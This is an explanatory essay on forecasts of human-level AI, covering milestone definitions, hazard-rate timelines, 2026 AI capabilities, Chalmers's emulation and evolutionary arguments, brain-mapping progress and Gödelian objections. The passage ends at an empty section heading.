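# Whether AI can reach human level within centuries, and how forecasts depend on sustained progress

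## What is being forecast, and where AI stands in December 2026

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that does most human tasks at least as well as people do. Scientists and philosophers have argued about its prospects since the early decades of computing. Some think such machines are possible in principle and will come within a few centuries if work continues, while others think nobody can build one. Among those who expect human-level AI, estimates of when it will arrive range from a few years to centuries away. People have made many dated predictions, some of them badly wrong. In 1965, for example, the statistician I. J. Good expected a machine far more intelligent than any person by 2000.

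The disagreement over human-level AI is partly about what machines will be able to do and partly about terminology. Forecasters use "human-level" for milestones that could be decades apart, and they shift between saying that something can happen and that it will happen soon.

### Possible, possible within centuries, likely by a given year

"Human-level AI is possible" is a claim about nature, that something other than a human brain could do what brains do. "It is possible within centuries" adds the claim that people will keep looking long enough to find a design. "It is likely by 2040" adds a claim about speed. Anyone who accepts the claim about 2040 has to accept the other two, but someone could accept those two and still doubt the date.

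In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers defended the premise that there will be human-level AI "before long, absent defeaters", where "before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban. Difficulty alone does not count as a defeater, so if people tried for five hundred years under good conditions and failed, the premise would be false. Chalmers was less confident about nearer dates. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, or by 2040.

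Evidence for one claim is usually weak evidence for another. If the brain is a physical machine and engineers can in principle copy what a machine does, that supports the claim that human-level AI is possible. But this would have been just as true in 1810, so it doesn't help predict which year to expect it. Good's missed date counts against his sense of timing, but hardly at all against the possibility. A year of striking results can change a forecast for 2030 a great deal, but it changes a forecast for 2300 much less, because anyone who expects three centuries of steady work has already allowed for many such years.

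### What counts as human level

Chalmers used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He measured intelligence wholly by behaviour, which sets aside whether the machine is conscious, and assumed for simplicity that a single scale of intelligence exists. His definitions include no list of tasks and no limit on cost.

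In a survey run by the group AI Impacts and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when the same holds for every occupation. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. For both milestones, respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

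HLMI and FAOL are close to the same event on paper, since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. Yet the researchers' combined forecast gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2047 and FAOL by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why. One of their guesses is that people read FAOL as requiring employers to adopt the machines, despite the instructions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), also describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. This gives the guess some support, since survey respondents probably misread the wording if specialists did.

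A later definition leaves out physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts). The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which it defines as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

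- It outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses two further milestones. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone concerns a single occupation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, say it is reached roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is much broader and means AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The original definition, in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, covers tasks a person could do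 remotely and requires the AI to be at least twice as fast as the experts and within a factor of five of their cost.

These milestones are far apart. A hypothetical machine could prove theorems better than any mathematician, outdo the best specialists at every other kind of desk work, and run fast and cheaply, yet be unable to do physical work such as repairing a boiler.

| Milestone | Human standard | Range of work | The machine that cannot repair a boiler |
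|---|---|---|---|
| AI (Chalmers) | Average human | Intelligence overall, judged by behaviour | Passes on most measures of intelligence |
| AI+ (Chalmers) | Most intelligent human | Intelligence overall, judged by behaviour | Probably passes |
| HLMI | Human workers, at lower cost | Every task | Fails |
| FAOL | Human workers, at lower cost | Every occupation | Fails |
| AGI (Longitudinal Expert AI Panel) | 90th-percentile professional | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | Passes |
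| SAR | Best human AI researchers | AI research | Passes |
| TED-AI | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Passes |

If the machine were worse at drafting contracts and teaching history but remained superb at mathematics and AI research, it would still qualify as SAR, but it would not meet the panel's definitions of AGI or TED-AI.

Any milestone that covers "every" task or occupation depends on the machine's weakest skill. In the discussion under *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, one reader argued that by the time an AI surpasses top experts in its worst subject, it will be far beyond them in most others. Another objection there was that some engineering jobs deep in the chip supply chain rely on years of very specific experience, so an AI might fail a strict test on its first day even if it could learn the job in a month with the engineers' help. The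 AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) relaxes the test accordingly. Its TED-AI must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company.

Differing definitions of AGI explain only part of the spread in forecasts. Sarma and colleagues call AGI a family of related concepts, but they also report that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often forecast very different dates.

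### Timelines, medians and hazard rates

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when a stated milestone arrives. Forecasters usually draw it as a cumulative curve, whose height at each year is the chance that the milestone has arrived by then. The curve never falls, and the median year is where it crosses 50%.

Grace and colleagues built such curves from only three points per respondent, each pairing a year with a probability. They fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's points and then averaged the curves.

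A median alone can mislead, because many timelines have a long tail. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to replace a leading project's whole coding staff by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The median was less than seven years away, but the forecast left a 10% chance that the milestone would take about sixty years or more.

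Some medians also come with a condition attached. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The much-quoted median year of 2050 assumes that this happens. Without the assumption, the chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The panel's 75% year is 2065, which becomes about 60% in the same way. So the year with a plain even chance falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (This is rough, since the medians of two separate questions need not belong to the same person.)

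The hazard rate is the chance that the milestone arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. With a constant hazard of 2%, the chance of arrival in the first year is 2%. In the second year it is 2% of the remaining 98%, or 1.96%, which brings the total to 3.96%. For any constant hazard *h*, the chance of arrival within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. At 2% a year, the total passes 50% in the 35th year.

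| Hazard rate | Within 10 years | Within 35 years | Within 100 years | Within 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 10% | 30% | 63% | 95% |
| 2% every year | 18% | 51% | 87% | 99.8% |
| 10% a year for ten years, then 1% | 65% | 73% | 86% | 98% |

The falling hazard in the bottom row suits a forecaster who thinks that present methods will either reach human level soon or stop yielding progress. That forecaster gives a 65% chance of human-level AI within the next decade, while one who assumes a steady hazard of 2% a year gives 18%. Their forecasts for the century differ by one percentage point.

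The table also shows how a small yearly chance grows to near certainty over centuries, provided that it stays above zero. A permanent ban or a collapse of industry would stop the cumulative chance from rising any further. For someone who gives a 20% chance that no machine can ever reach the milestone, the cumulative chance can never exceed 80%.

### AI in December 2026

The strongest current systems work as agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out many-step tasks using tools such as a browser or code editor, without a person directing each step. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes several trials of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In one, he gave the model a single prompt and a tiny keyboard with no public programming instructions. The model read the code of the keyboard's control apps and wrote six working games for the device. In another,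 he asked it to start a business. It screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments and produced a sample product with pricing and a marketing plan. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get this from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester, but he stopped the trial before learning whether the model could run the business.

The model's weak points were taste and judgment. When asked to turn W. H. Auden's notoriously hard 1941 literature course into something fun, it first made an accurate but joyless website, then a children's game. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but noticed none of them unprompted. Mollick called the model "almost" AGI, by the standard of an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. That standard leaves out physical work and most whole jobs.

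AI looks less capable under stricter grading. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to automate its own staff. Six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results by the standard they expect of human work, and the two leading models averaged 65%. In November, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for an employee. Hong and colleagues say AI does so much better on ordinary benchmarks because designers favor tasks that are easy to grade and often calibrate them against earlier AI instead of people, and because developers sometimes train models for the test.

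METR, an AI evaluation organisation, measures AI ability by time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026, according to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Equal multiples on this scale do not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

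Tests are becoming less able to measure what the best AI models can do. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's ability. But the model sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and it chose poor measures of success to pursue on an open-ended research problem. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR (2026) found that the successor model, Mythos 5.2, was substantially better at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, with stated uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

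Evidence that AI now speeds up AI development has shifted attention from whether AI can reach human level to when it will. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of work with internal data and staff interviews. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with about 80% of the acceleration tentatively attributed to AI assistance. The speedup estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central estimate.

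This assessment was the biggest single reason Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts. All of them now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The SAR forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, which Chalmers would call a defeater. Neither milestone requires a machine that can do physical work such as repairing a boiler, and the tests behind the current excitement all take place on a computer. These tests are directly relevant to SAR, less directly relevant to TED-AI, and only weakly relevant to HLMI.

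## The view that human-level AI is achievable within centuries

Chalmers argued in 2010 that, absent defeaters, human-level AI will arrive within centuries. This is the first premise of a longer argument about AI above human level (AI+) and far above it (AI++), and the only premise that bears on whether machines can reach human level. He gave two arguments for it. The emulation argument is that people will learn to copy the workings of a brain in an artificial system. The evolutionary argument is that people can produce by design what evolution produced without foresight.

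Chalmers set out his premises one by one so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was wrong. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries. In a 2012 reply, Chalmers counted about four that wholeheartedly favoured the conclusion and about seven that wholeheartedly rejected it. He said only three of those seven engaged with the arguments in detail.

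### Why Chalmers chose centuries

At the time, most people who expected human-level AI predicted it within decades. Besides Good's forecast for 2000, Chalmers listed three others. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky once predicted an intelligence explosion by 2021, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2030. Good's and Yudkowsky's dates have passed, but the 2030 deadline for Vinge's and Kurzweil's predictions is still four years away.

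Chalmers distrusted both of the usual ways of estimating such dates. Some forecasters extended the growth of computing power, but he thought the main obstacle was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Others, including Kurzweil, estimated when engineers would be able to emulate a whole brain, but he sensed that most neuroscientists found those estimates too optimistic. He was also cautious because the pioneers of one AI method after another had promised quick success and been disappointed.

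David Chalmers's "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" uses a timeframe of centuries for human-level AI, which makes the claim conservative while keeping it close enough to the present to be interesting. The timeframe is more a safety margin than a best guess, since Chalmers put the odds of human-level AI by 2100 at better than even.

Allowing centuries also makes the premise less vulnerable to discouraging evidence. One commentator, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, objected that existing AI showed how far off human-level AI was. Chalmers replied that this distance might cast doubt on forecasts of years, and perhaps of decades, but cast little doubt on a forecast of centuries. The reply is fair, but it means that nobody alive in 2010 could expect to see the premise proved false.

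### Defeaters and undefined terms

Both arguments need a link between being able to build human-level AI and actually building it. Chalmers assumed that people who can do something will do it if they are motivated enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable. He therefore distinguished motivational defeaters, which include a lack of interest and deliberate prevention by legal, financial or military means, from situational defeaters, which include disasters and resource shortages. He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely to interrupt the path to superintelligence. But when he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not try it, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first.

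The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk in New York and thought it nearly empty. He complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++, gave no positive reasons for his premises, and counted anything that people or nature might put in the way as a "defeater". He said the argument therefore amounts to claiming that something is true unless something else proves it false.

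Chalmers dealt with most of this in the published paper. It defines all three levels of AI and gives "before long" a length. He also limited defeaters to things that stop people from using a capacity they already have, because a looser definition would have made the conclusion almost trivial. (Pigliucci was not among the 26 commentators, and the 2012 reply does not discuss him.)

Part of the complaint still holds, because Chalmers admitted in a footnote that resource limits could count either as defeaters or as a lack of capacity. If emulating a brain takes more computer memory than any society could build, a defender of the premise could call that a defeater, while a critic could call it proof that people never had the capacity. "Intelligence" is also still hard to measure. Chalmers showed that his longer argument could replace the word with particular abilities, such as skill at programming,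 but anyone who does this has to say which abilities count as human level.

The economist Robin Hanson accepted all three of Chalmers's premises but thought the conclusion too weak to matter, according to *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), the guest editor's overview of the commentaries. Hanson argued that intelligence far beyond today's would arrive eventually without any special event, because average IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect) and culture develops as well. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the deadline. Three points a decade is only 90 points in 300 years, which might produce people at the level of AI+ but nothing close to AI++.

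In *When Is "Soon"?*, a later blog post that quotes the 2012 reply, Hanson argued that "soon" is uninformative unless one says soon compared with what. Someone who learns that they will soon die of cancer wants to know whether they will die before there is a cure, or before their children are grown. Hanson was criticising Chalmers's fears about conflict between people and far more powerful machines, where the relative speed of many changes matters more than the date of any one change.

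A calendar deadline is good enough for asking whether human-level AI will arrive within centuries, but Hanson's advice is useful for judging Chalmers's condition, "absent defeaters". If the research needs 50 years and serious defeaters occur once every 500 years, the condition excludes very little. If the research needs 500 years and serious defeaters occur every 50, Chalmers's premise could be true even though human-level AI is unlikely.

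### The emulation argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate it.
3. An emulation of the brain would be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers used "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ appears to be a machine in this sense, and he saw little evidence that the brain is an exception. But he did not consider the matter settled, because human-level AI may be impossible if something nonphysical helps to drive behaviour and nobody can copy it. J. R. Lucas, Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus argued on other grounds that no computer can match the human mind. John Searle argued that even a successful emulation of a brain need not have a mind.

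The claim that an emulation would be AI is close to true by definition. Chalmers used "emulation" to mean a simulation of the brain's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour, and he judged intelligence by behaviour alone. An emulation that behaves roughly like the original person therefore counts as human-level AI.

The remaining premise, that people will be able to emulate a brain before long, is the one that sets the time limit. Chalmers argued from physics that people can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as they like, and that simulating all of a machine's microscopic processes emulates the machine. This supports emulation in principle but not by any particular date, and a particle-by-particle simulation of a brain might stay out of reach for far longer than a few centuries. He also argued from history that scientists keep getting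 better at understanding and simulating biological machines, and he saw no sign of a limit. But even without a visible limit, this progress could take one century or ten to reach emulation of a human brain.

In 2012, Chalmers thought it more than likely that by 2100 people would be able to simulate very well individual cells, their connections and their plasticity (the way connections change with experience). He allowed another century for any remaining structure inside neurons and for the overall architecture of the brain, and one more for a body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates", not science. The time limit in the emulation argument therefore depends on an informed guess, though the argument's other premises have much firmer support.

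Several commentators attacked the emulation argument at this point. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield stressed that neurons constantly adapt, and Francis Heylighen argued that a brain is inseparable from its environment. Awret took both to reject the premise that the brain is a machine as well as the emulation premise. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky doubted that anyone could simulate microscopic processes arbitrarily closely. Chalmers replied that a simulation could include the chemistry that makes neurons adapt, as well as a body and a culture, and that an approximate copy would be enough. His replies are convincing about what is possible, but they also add to the work required, which matters because the argument is that human-level AI is achievable within centuries.

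### How far brain emulation has come

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines emulation more strictly than Chalmers does. It requires an emulation to match a brain's outputs by reproducing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail, while a simulation only has to match the outputs. The report's example is a language model trained on a person's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but, if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, would probably make one up. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

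Building an emulation involves mapping the brain's wiring, recording its activity, and running a model that fits both. Mapping has advanced most visibly. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses (the junctions between neurons). In September 2026, another international team released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. The map covers 166,700 neurons, according to *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, a release from Britain's public research funder, UKRI.

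A human brain has up to 100 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as the male fly map. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of mapping at about $16,500 per neuron for the original roundworm map and roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost about $10 trillion. The true figure would probably be higher, since mammalian neurons are large and intricate and people still have to check the software's tracing. If the cost per neuron fell by the same factor again, the total would be about $60 billion, which a rich country could afford if it badly wanted the map.

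Recording the brain's activity is further behind than mapping its wiring. Researchers can now use calcium imaging to follow about a million neurons at once in a mouse's cortex, and nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish. But nobody has recorded every spike from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the gap between mapping and recording to last, leaving complete wiring diagrams of brains whose activity has only been sampled. Researchers would then have to infer what each neuron does from its structure and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

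Brain simulations have grown very large, but size is a poor guide to progress. Researchers have used big clusters of graphics processors to run models with nearly as many neurons as a human brain, but the neurons were much simplified and the wiring was not based on a map of any real human brain. The fly models are smaller and more informative. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a simulated fly that the San Francisco company Eon Systems demonstrated in March 2026. It has the same 139,255 neurons as the FlyWire map. Each model neuron adds up incoming signals, gradually loses charge and fires when it crosses a threshold. The network drives a simulated body that walks, turns and grooms its antennae.

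The simulated fly can't learn, because its model has no rules for changing the connections. The description of the demonstration comes from a technology company's website, so it is weaker evidence than the published maps. If it is accurate, wiring alone can explain a good deal of simple behaviour. The demonstration is much less informative about people, who spend years learning most of what they can do.

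The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a more ambitious project, announced in November, to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. This approach avoids copying a brain neuron by neuron, but its usefulness and feasibility are in doubt. Even if it works, a model that learns to predict brain data might be only a simulation in the strict sense, although a good enough one could still meet Chalmers's test of behaviour.

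None of this puts the field behind Chalmers's schedule, which allowed until 2100 for cells, connections and plasticity. Researchers have mapped a fly's neural connections, but plasticity is still missing. The recent work does, however, weaken his suggestion that brute-force copying could succeed without much theoretical understanding. Zanichelli and colleagues say nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. The candidates include hormones, particular proteins and glia, the non-neuronal cells of the brain. Without knowing what can be left out, researchers would have to copy everything, which would be enormously harder.

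Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, which is partly why progress has been slow.

Chalmers named machine learning as one possible way to reach human level, along with emulation and artificial evolution, and doubted that anyone would succeed by writing the program by hand. The leading systems of 2026 were built with machine learning, and they are now better evidence for his opening premise than any work on brain emulation, which remains a fallback in case machine learning stalls.

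### The evolutionary argument

The evolutionary argument starts from the premise that evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and without miracles. If evolution could do that, people can produce AI before long. So, absent defeaters, they will.

Few scientists would dispute that evolution produced human intelligence. The argument also assumes that if evolution could do this, engineers can do it within centuries. The reasoning is that engineers should be much faster because they can set goals and plan, which natural selection cannot. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, split this into two claims, that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce and that anything that was not extremely hard for evolution will not be extremely hard for engineers.

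As Shulman and Bostrom point out, the evolutionary record cannot justify optimism about human ingenuity. Someone who was optimistic enough about AI researchers would not need evidence from evolution at all, since they would expect the researchers to succeed even if human-level intelligence had been extremely hard to evolve. The evolutionary argument therefore gives some reason to think the problem is soluble, but the claim that engineers will solve it "before long" needs other evidence.

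A less obvious flaw in the claim about evolution is that people cannot simply infer from their own existence that intelligence is easy to evolve, because of an observation selection effect. Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, every civilisation that looks back at its own history will find that intelligence evolved there, because otherwise nobody would be looking.

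How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You know this, and you find yourself in one of rooms 1 to 10. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

- Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. Heads made a room number of 10 or below certain, and tails gave it a chance of 1 in 100. The probability of heads is therefore 100/101, or about 99%.
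- The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. Before you see your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. The low number then favours heads by the same factor, and the probability comes back to one half.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) strongly supports the evolutionary argument. If intelligence evolves easily, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us, so SIA makes easy evolution overwhelmingly probable. Even evidence favouring hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one would barely change this. Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to SIA, but many people will see such an extreme result as a reason to distrust it. SIA also makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, provided one initially gave that a probability above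 zero.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), our existence is no evidence either way about how easily intelligence evolves, provided that the reference class consists of evolved intelligent beings. Observers must come from a planet where intelligence evolved at least once, so we need evidence that this selection effect cannot explain. One example is that some ingredients of intelligence evolved more than once on Earth. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved impressive intelligence on separate branches. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food.

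Evolving a crow's brain from a simple nervous system therefore probably did not require extraordinary luck. But the animals in these examples all inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, so the evolution of neurons could have been a fluke. The later step to human-level intelligence could also have been a fluke, since no other surviving lineage reached it, although that may be because humans took over the niche and drove their closest competitors extinct.

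The timing of evolution suggests that intelligence on Earth could have required a few hard steps, but probably not dozens. A step is hard if it would normally take longer than the whole period in which Earth can support life. On planets where intelligence appears, the chance that *n* hard steps are complete by a given time grows with the *n*th power of that time. Intelligence appeared here about four fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period. If one hard step were required, intelligence would appear at least this early on 80% of the planets where it appears. With seven, the share is 0.8⁷, or 21%, and with twenty it is about 1%. Shulman and Bostrom also conclude, with high confidence, that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

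The physicist Brandon Carter drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same timing. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect it to have appeared much earlier, so its late arrival suggests that at least one step was hard and that most Earth-like planets never produce it. The implications for AI depend on which step was hard. Engineers can ignore the step if it was the origin of life or of complex cells, since computers don't need a metabolism, but they may have to solve it too if it involved brains.

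### Rerunning evolution on a computer

Engineers could also try to copy the process of evolution instead of its result. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power this would take. They put the number of neurons in all living insects at about 10²⁴ and allowed 10²⁵ for all animals together. Running a billion years of evolution in one year means simulating those neurons a billion times faster than real time. With the most detailed neuron models, which take about 10¹⁰ operations per second per neuron, the total is 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10¹⁰, or 10⁴⁴ operations per second. They give 10³¹ as the bottom of the range, but the least demanding neuron model they list leads to about 10³⁴.

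The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶ operations per second. Computing power was growing tenfold roughly every 6.7 years, so even a century of growth at that rate would have added only 15 powers of ten. Shulman and Bostrom therefore doubted that this method could work within a century.

Chalmers allowed a longer period, "within centuries". At the same rate, computers would reach 10³⁴ operations per second after about 120 years and 10⁴⁴ after about 190, both within that period. But that is a very long time for a trend in computing to last, and the estimate omits the computation needed to simulate bodies and an environment. It also assumes that one planet's worth of evolution is enough to produce intelligence. The computation needed could also be lower, because engineers could select directly for intelligence and skip most of what happened in evolution, such as the development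 of resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation by 5 powers of ten or 25.

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument but do not refute it. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers accepted that these doubts were serious enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role and rely mainly on the argument from emulation. He noted that one sound argument for the premise would be enough.

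### Soares's version

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, defended a bolder form of the view in MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015). He said that MIRI's researchers mostly lacked strong beliefs about timing, but expected human-equivalent machine intelligence eventually, "likely within a century, barring catastrophe". This deadline is earlier than Chalmers's, and it allows fewer exceptions. A hundred-year government ban on the research would not contradict Chalmers's premise, because a ban is a defeater, but it would make Soares's forecast look wrong unless a ban counts as a catastrophe.

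Soares made a different argument from evolution, in answer to people who think the algorithms behind general intelligence are too complex for anyone to program for many centuries. The genus *Homo* split from its relatives only about 2.8 million years ago, which is very little time for natural selection. He argued that whatever separates people from other apes therefore cannot be extremely complicated, and that most of the building blocks must already have been present in chimpanzees. Since dolphins are fairly intelligent too, the building blocks may go back to the mouse-sized ancestor that humans and dolphins share. Soares found it hard to believe that matching a mouse would take centuries, given how fast AI was improving, though his argument from evolution does not rule it out.

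The short duration of the last stretch of human evolution is more informative than the fact that intelligence evolved. It fits the finding that at most one hard step came after the split from chimpanzees. But even one hard step would be enough to make the duration misleading. If the final change was simple in form but extremely improbable, observers would still find that it had happened quickly, because they exist only where it happened in time. A short evolutionary history also does not make the starting point easy to build. Soares relied on progress in AI for that part of the argument, just as Chalmers relied on progress in neuroscience.

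Soares argued that brains are physical systems, in response to the objection that they do something no computer can replicate. If certain versions of the Church–Turing thesis hold, he argued, a computer can in principle reproduce the input and output behaviour of any physical system. The thesis is roughly that a simple idealised computer can carry out any step-by-step calculation, and the versions he needs extend it to physical processes. He added that even if people have a special feature that computers lack, such as conscious experience, it would matter here only if it stopped engineers from designing machines that solve problems.

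## The view that human-level AI cannot be built

The arguments for human-level AI assume that a machine can in principle do whatever a brain does. The philosopher J. R. Lucas denied this in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose later defended a similar argument at book length. Other critics accept that a suitable program may exist but think people could never write it, or never find it in a feasible amount of time. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts such objections into those that a task is impossible to compute, that computing it would take far too long, and that it is quick to compute but too hard to learn from data.

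### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

Lucas and Penrose relied on a theorem about formal systems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules that a machine could apply to list every theorem that follows. For any such system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel constructed a statement G that amounts to "F cannot prove this statement". If F is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, then F cannot prove G, which makes G true.

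The argument against machine minds then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a machine can prove exactly what a human mathematician can prove. Its axioms and rules form a system F.
2. The mathematician can construct G for that system and see that it is true.
3. F cannot prove G.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the machine cannot, and the machine was not a match after all.

The same steps apply to any other machine, which is why Lucas concluded that none could equal a mind.

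The weak point is the second step. The mathematician knows that G is true only if she knows that F is consistent, and F can also prove that G is true *if* F is consistent. A system that captured everything a mathematician can do would be enormously complicated, and nobody could tell by inspection whether it was consistent. It might not be, since mathematicians make mistakes. Penrose concluded that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound calculation procedure" (quoted in the essay *Paradigms for computation*). This leaves open that they use an unsound procedure, or a sound one that nobody can recognise as sound. Penrose found both options implausible and decided that mathematical understanding is not computation.

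Chalmers replied that human-level AI need not be a classical computer, or a computer of any kind. Penrose thought the brain was a physical mechanism that relies on quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. If he was right, engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same processes. Human-level AI would still be possible, but its arrival within centuries would be much less certain, because nobody has shown that the brain uses such processes and nobody knows how to engineer them.

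So far nobody has needed Chalmers's answer. According to *Paradigms for computation*, many intelligent people took Gödel to have shown that computers could never do mathematics. In 2026 AI disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In June the blog Computational Complexity (2026) called this an impressive achievement. In October AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. These systems run on ordinary digital hardware. Their results don't refute Penrose's more careful claim, because a computer can in principle find any theorem of a formal system by searching through its proofs one by one. Testing that claim would require a mathematical truth that people can establish and no computer can, and nobody has exhibited one.

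*AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)*, a 2025 paper by the pseudonymous ICBTheory, restates the argument and adds results by Alan Turing, Henry Rice and Claude Shannon to Gödel's. Rice's theorem, for example, shows that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given behaviour. As far as anyone knows, people cannot do this either. Theorems of this kind rule out a procedure that is right in every case, but human-level AI only has to be right about as often as people are.

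### Skill without rules

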